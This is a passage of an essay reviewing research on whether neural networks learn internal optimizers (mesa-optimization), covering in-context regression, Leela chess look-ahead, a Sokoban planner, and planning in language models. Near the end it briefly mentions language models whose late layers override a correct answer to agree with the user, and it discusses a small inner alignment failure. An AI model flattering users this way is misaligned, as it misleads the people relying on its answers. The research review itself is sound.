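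The match was looser in deeper networks. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. The researchers could match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer, but for five layers this took ten additional tuned parameters. Standard softmax attention also matched the construction less closely than linear attention did. The evidence for literal gradient descent is therefore strongest for shallow networks with linear attention, which least resemble working language models.

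The commenter who had cited the papers also relied on experiments by Garg and colleagues, who trained 12-layer transformers to learn small neural networks from examples in the prompt. The transformers performed about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples, and averaging the nearest examples could not explain this. The result is good evidence for a fairly general learning procedure, but that procedure can't be the same 5,000 steps, because 12 layers are too few to run them in sequence. The commenter also cited Akyürek and colleagues, who trained a probe to read the true weights of a linear model from a transformer's internal state. The probe appeared to work better at later layers, as one would expect if the network was gradually refining an estimate.

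*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, by Dai, Sun and colleagues, extended the claim to GPT. It showed that attention can be rewritten as a gradient update, and concluded that GPT computes "meta-gradients" from the examples in its prompt. The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it works for any linear attention layer, even one with random weights. Such a layer adds up values vᵢ according to the match between keys kᵢ and a query q, which gives (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q, and a gradient update to a linear model is also a sum of products of this kind. To show that the layer has learned to optimize, one would have to show that its values behave like errors on some loss.

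In the regression experiments, the researchers had trained the models specifically to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. Their sequences were lists of numbers from simulated systems, in the simplest of which an unknown matrix turns each state into the next. They hypothesized that the network fits its own estimate Φ of that matrix as it reads, by minimizing

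Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{t′+1} − Φs_{t′}‖²,

where the sum runs over the states s seen so far. They borrowed the 2019 vocabulary and called this the mesa-objective.

The first layer of the trained networks joined each state to the one before it, in effect producing a training set of inputs and answers. Later layers behaved as if they were fitting a linear model to these pairs. A standard transformer with seven attention layers predicted about as accurately as seven steps of the researchers' own optimizer, which they had tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformer. For a six-layer network with linear attention, the researchers found a formula that reproduced its performance with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. The formula was too convoluted to interpret directly as an optimization algorithm, so they relied on probes for that interpretation.

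They also designed a "mesa-layer", which replaces attention and solves the fitting problem exactly at every position. A two-layer network containing one was the strongest model they tested. As with TreeQN, building an optimizer into a network doesn't show that training would produce one. But the result is what we would expect if ordinary layers approximate the same solution, because a layer that computes it exactly should then perform better.

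One of their results looks like a small, harmless inner alignment failure. They gave the trained networks a list of separate examples in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The networks still paired every element with the next, so they learned from the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂) as well as the useful pair (x₁, y₁), which made their predictions worse than necessary. The networks had carried over a procedure that suited the training sequences to a task where part of its objective made no sense.

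Mathematical work from 2024 supports a restricted version of the claim. Training a one-layer linear transformer on next-element prediction provably leads to a step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem if the sequences meet a certain condition. For data in general, it provably does not lead to plain gradient descent. Even when the condition holds, the learned optimizer recovers the true distribution only if the data meet a further, stronger requirement.

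### From regression to language

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether any of this applies to real language models. They pointed out that earlier experiments had trained models explicitly for in-context learning, whereas language models pick it up as a by-product of their training. The next-element experiments remove that difference, but another remains. In the regression problems, the examples contain everything there is to learn. A language model given the prompt "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" has already learned in training that the capital of Egypt is Cairo, and the examples only indicate which question it should answer.

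Some in-context learning seems to work by a simpler mechanism, an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. In the numerical example above, retrieving the answer of the best match would give 4 instead of 6. Researchers had found that large language models can follow random walks on a graph that they see only in the prompt, and that the models' internal representations rearrange to reflect the graph. Some took this as a sign that the models flexibly reorganize their representations to do the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that induction circuits fully account for the models' performance, and that disabling the attention heads involved made performance substantially worse.

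Both mechanisms probably exist. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues note that both mechanisms must first join neighbouring elements before using them. In high-dimensional problems, the later layers of their networks behaved more like linear fitting than like retrieval. So "in-context learning" describes an ability, and its presence in a language model does not show that the model runs an optimizer.

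The result is also little evidence about how easily training discovers longer optimization procedures. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argued that looping optimization algorithms should be hard for gradient descent to find. Its author at first thought the regression work had refuted this, but kept the argument because the evidence was a variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers with very particular training problems. That seems right for long loops, but the experiments do show that a few steps of a clean algorithm can fit into a forward pass, one per layer, when the task calls for them. This is an exception to what Hobbhahn and Peigné expected, though in a setting far from chess or language.

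### Whether this counts as mesa-optimization

Readers of the regression work disagreed about whether it showed mesa-optimization. Some saw it as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist, because the networks run an optimization algorithm on a particular objective, which seems to meet the 2019 definition. On this view, it doesn't matter that the objective is harmless, because if only power-seeking agents could be optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not be one either.

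Critics replied that the definition also requires the objective to be explicitly represented. The trained attention layer computes one fixed formula, which happens to be the slope of a loss, and is different from a program that can differentiate any loss it receives. With absolute error instead of squared error, for instance, the first step from zero would use only the sign of each yᵢ, which a linear layer cannot compute. The critics argued that if an optimizer doesn't have to be able to change its objective, the label applies to every program, because one can always invent a function that the program's behavior maximizes.

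The first part of this objection is hard to apply consistently. Flint's program for finding the square root of two never evaluates (x² − 2)². It only subtracts a multiple of the slope, yet few people would deny that it optimizes. "Empty" is also too strong for the claim about attention, which made specific, testable predictions about the weights that partly failed in the deeper networks. But the critics are right that the attention layer is far from Wentworth's general-purpose search. The prompt can change which line the layer fits, but not the criterion for a good fit. A defender of the label came to agree that retargetability makes sense as a requirement, then asked how much of it is enough. There may be no clear cutoff, since a network might switch between three losses depending on its prompt, or might need a researcher to change a parameter inside it.

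For safety, the content of the objective matters more than its flexibility. Squared error on the numbers in a prompt does not rank outcomes in the world, so the usual concerns about an optimizer seeking power to achieve its goal don't arise. In a later exchange, one participant proposed calling learned processes that only improve a model's predictions "mesa-induction" and keeping "mesa-optimizer" for something more like an agent. The other accepted the term but still regarded induction as a restricted type of optimization. Evidence that models plan ahead did not persuade the first participant, because planning can also be a way of predicting. A model that predicts chess games, for example, may have to work out what both players will do next without favouring either.

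## What experiments show about the post's predictions

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes several predictions that experiments could refute. The broadest is that a network trained on a problem that people usually solve with an optimizer will not apply one procedure repeatedly, as human-designed solutions do. For networks trained on the knapsack problem, mazes and chess, Hobbhahn and Peigné expect heuristics that share aspects of the standard procedure but otherwise differ from it. They also predict that a general-purpose language model such as GPT-3 does not call an internal optimizer when it plays chess, and that most of its moves come from highly refined heuristics. If so, the model should use different circuits for chess and Go, even though Monte Carlo tree search could in principle play both.

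Many different results would fit these predictions. A heuristic with "aspects of" an optimization procedure could be almost anything short of the textbook algorithm, so the clearest way to refute the first prediction is to find a network that repeats a single step.

### The knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, one chooses items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 4. Item A weighs 3 and is worth 5, while B and C each weigh 2 and are worth 3. An obvious heuristic is to start with the items that have the most value per unit of weight. A goes in first, because its value per unit is 1.67 and the others' is 1.5. That leaves too little room for B or C, so the total value is 5, although B and C together would fit and are worth 6.

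Dynamic programming finds the better answer by solving smaller versions of the problem and reusing the results. Let V(i, w) be the best value one can get from the first i items with a limit of w. The best choice either leaves out item i, with weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, or includes it, so

V(i, w) = max[ V(i − 1, w), vᵢ + V(i − 1, w − wᵢ) ],

where the second option is available only if the item fits. Applying this rule row by row gives:

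| Items available | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last entry compares leaving C out, which gives 5, with taking C, which gives 3, and filling the remaining weight of 2 with B, which gives another 3.

This algorithm is clean, since the same rule produces every entry, but it would suit a transformer better than MCTS does. Each row depends only on the row above, so a layer could compute a whole row in parallel, and the example would need about three such steps. A commenter on the post expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight to learn the dynamic programming solution, and thought a shallower one might still learn an approximation. If the network works row by row, the depth it needs depends on the number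 of items instead of the maximum weight, but depth still matters. One of the post's authors planned to look into this and wrote that finding the algorithm "would change my view on mesa optimization quite a bit".

Nobody seems to have published such a test since. *KNARsack* (2025) trains networks on knapsack problems, but supervises them on the intermediate steps of dynamic programming. The prediction is about what a network discovers from problems and answers alone, so this part remains open.

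### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have studied chess much more closely. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with MCTS. They removed the search and kept the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass and is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network processes each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model processes a word, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

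Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where calculation would matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn separately, so they call the rook move the "third move".

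The main technique was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal values for one square at one layer from the second run into the first. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original values for that square held information used to choose it. The researchers picked alterations that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid detecting simple heuristics that both shared.

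At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a drop of 1.88 takes a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

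One attention head also seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing a single attention weight in this head, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

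Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. A player who sees the knight sacrifice and the checkmate behind it has looked ahead along one line, but search also requires following other lines and choosing between them by where they lead. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for search. Their version of Leela was also trained to imitate MCTS results from an earlier model, so, like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learned from a search algorithm.

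Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for evidence that Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it was about evenly split between two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if the two lines were competing. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified seemed to respond to the same patterns of moves whether they came early or late in a line. Other heads mattered in other types of position, and the mechanisms depended on whether checkmate was near.

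This is closer to search, but nobody has identified a separate step that scores the lines. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### The case for pattern recognition

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, LessWrong user p.b. (2024) had already argued that Leela plays by matching patterns that span several moves, including which squares the pieces will need to reach. Such a network needs to see many versions of a pattern in training, whereas an algorithm should also work on unusual positions. p.b. therefore tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, taking 193,704 from the website of a German chess problem association and keeping the 1,895 that had normal rules, a verified solution and exactly one winning move.

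Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of these. It solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, although longer ones should have been harder if it was finding the move by calculating. Leela's network also estimates its chance of winning. For the checkmates it solved, this estimate stayed around 40% regardless of length, much lower than a person would give after seeing a forced checkmate. For those it missed, the estimate was around 30%.

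The winning estimates are more convincing evidence than the comparison by length. As p.b. mentions, that comparison is confounded because short problems probably have more surprising first moves. One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied that the composed problems may be too hard, so that Leela often picks the right first move because the move looks natural, not because it has calculated why the move works. Discarding the puzzles that a weaker network could solve was meant to exclude such cases.

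The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. The paper's author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results also fit a mixture, in which the network relies mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead. This mixture is close to what Hobbhahn and Peigné had predicted.

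### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the two parts of this mixture interact. They fed the internal values after each layer of Leela into the part of the network that selects the move, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move, but Leela's final output is a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using selection rules like those of the original look-ahead study. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them.

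Look-ahead seems to work in these positions. The third move's square is again unusually important, and a probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favor safe moves, while 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. To test whether this tendency causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values at layer 13 to reduce its emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

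The intervention probably does more than remove an override. In a more general set of puzzles, it also let Leela solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves tend to solve puzzles, so a general push towards attacking play would help with many of them. Leela newly solved 519 puzzles in that set but failed 129 it had previously solved. Still, the result makes it likely that a preference for safety is a large part of the explanation. The training objective does not seem to be at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move.

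The chess prediction holds up fairly well. Leela's network combines look-ahead with heuristics that sometimes override it, and nobody has found a loop resembling MCTS in the network. But the look-ahead is more organized than one might expect from a grandmaster with a second to move, since particular attention heads pass information between the squares of particular future moves. Nobody has fully described how the look-ahead works, so it could still include a repeated procedure.

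### A recurrent network that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how one network plays the game. The network is recurrent, with three layers that run three times for every move. Its designers trained it with reinforcement learning and gave it no model of the game.

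The network's memory consists of channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid. Many of these are "path channels" that stand for a direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. The network builds its plan as follows:

- It first activates squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- A set of weights then extends these fragments a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights favour straight lines over turns.
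- Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a path that has run into trouble, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge. This is a form of backtracking.
- Where two routes conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the network had stored in them, so that it had to rely on the current picture of the level. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels could explain only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 by 10 grids solved a 40 by 40 level.

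The Sokoban network does repeat one procedure, which is simple enough to write as a short program. Hobbhahn and Peigné had excluded recurrent networks like this one from their first prediction. Without that exception, the result would refute the prediction. The result also gives some support to their reasoning for the exception, since a network that could reuse its layers learned to do so.

It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. An earlier paper on the same type of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), concluded with low confidence that the network does not choose between plans by their predicted value, because the researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. Extra computing time helped the network solve more levels, but the benefit did not track how many positions the search algorithm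 A* had to explore.

The 2025 paper goes further and states that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. In this account, the activations in the path channels work like a value function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activations. A talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously calls this "sort of a value function". The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a longer plan should have a lower value, but the activations do not reflect a plan's length. The agent tends to take shorter routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

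The network therefore meets the search half of the 2019 definition reasonably well, because it develops competing paths and selects one. It is doubtful that it meets the other half, an explicitly represented objective, because some of what the agent optimizes is in the timing of the procedure, where a researcher looking for a stored objective would miss it. The network is a better example of a mesa-optimizer than an attention layer that fits a line, but it is still an imperfect one.

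### Mazes and trees

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes a project to look for search in small transformers. The researchers give a GPT-style network a list of connections between the squares of a maze, along with a start and a target, and train it to write out the path. They suggest several things it might learn, such as discarding dead ends or following several paths in parallel. They expect that it will at least have to represent future positions at each fork, because it cannot recover from a wrong turn there. The researchers present these ideas as hypotheses, so this post does not settle the maze prediction. They also acknowledge that sophisticated search may be hard to tell apart from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes.

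The mazes in that project mostly have no loops, which makes them trees, with a single path between any two points. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a different transformer, which finds paths in binary trees. According to the summary in *Spectral Journey* (2025), the six-layer model learned an iterative mechanism that it applies at each layer. This is the clearest evidence against the first prediction, because the network repeats a similar step across its layers even though it has no recurrence. Hobbhahn and Peigné had considered such repetition a poor use of space.

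The tree study does not show that transformers generally solve such problems this way. *Spectral Journey* reports that a different transformer, trained to find shortest paths in graphs, learned to represent the connections as vectors and choose a route by the distances between them. The paper leaves open how much the number of layers affects which method a network learns. Jenner and colleagues also point out that work like the tree study uses models built for research, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. The prediction therefore fails for at least one small network on a task with an easy iterative solution, much as it did for the networks that learned a step of gradient descent per layer.

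### Language models

No study seems to have directly tested whether a general-purpose language model uses an internal optimizer to play chess. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. This fits the prediction well, because arithmetic has simple algorithms that children learn at school.

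Lindsey and colleagues (2025), however, found signs of planning when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the model already represented words that could end it, and when the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model ended the line differently. This is look-ahead, but it does not require an optimizer that the model also uses elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt under study.

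The prediction about chess and Go also appears to be untested. Hobbhahn and Peigné suggested giving a model equivalent situations in both games and seeing where its circuits diverge. Leela uses different attention heads for different types of chess position, which makes separate circuits for separate games seem plausible. But the reuse of one head at several depths suggests that the games might share some components, as Wentworth would expect. For the test to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance how much the circuits can overlap and still count as "different", since a model will presumably use some of the same components for both games.

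### What carries over from toy models

The pessimism about toy models in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* looks partly right, though one author softened it in the comments. Researchers have not traced a planning mechanism from a small network into a large language model. Jenner and colleagues thought the tree-search result suggested that Leela might contain similar algorithms, but they expected Leela to be much harder to explain in the same detail. The Sokoban findings did recur in four other networks, but these had the same design and differed only in their training runs.

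Methods for studying networks have carried over from one network to another better than findings about specific mechanisms. Patching and probing are useful in both small networks and Leela, and some broad patterns also recur. Sandmann and colleagues point to language models in which a correct answer can be read from an intermediate layer, but late layers override it after the prompt has shown false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user. Studying a chess network could not have shown how a language model does this, but it can give researchers a reason to check the intermediate layers before concluding that a model cannot solve a problem.
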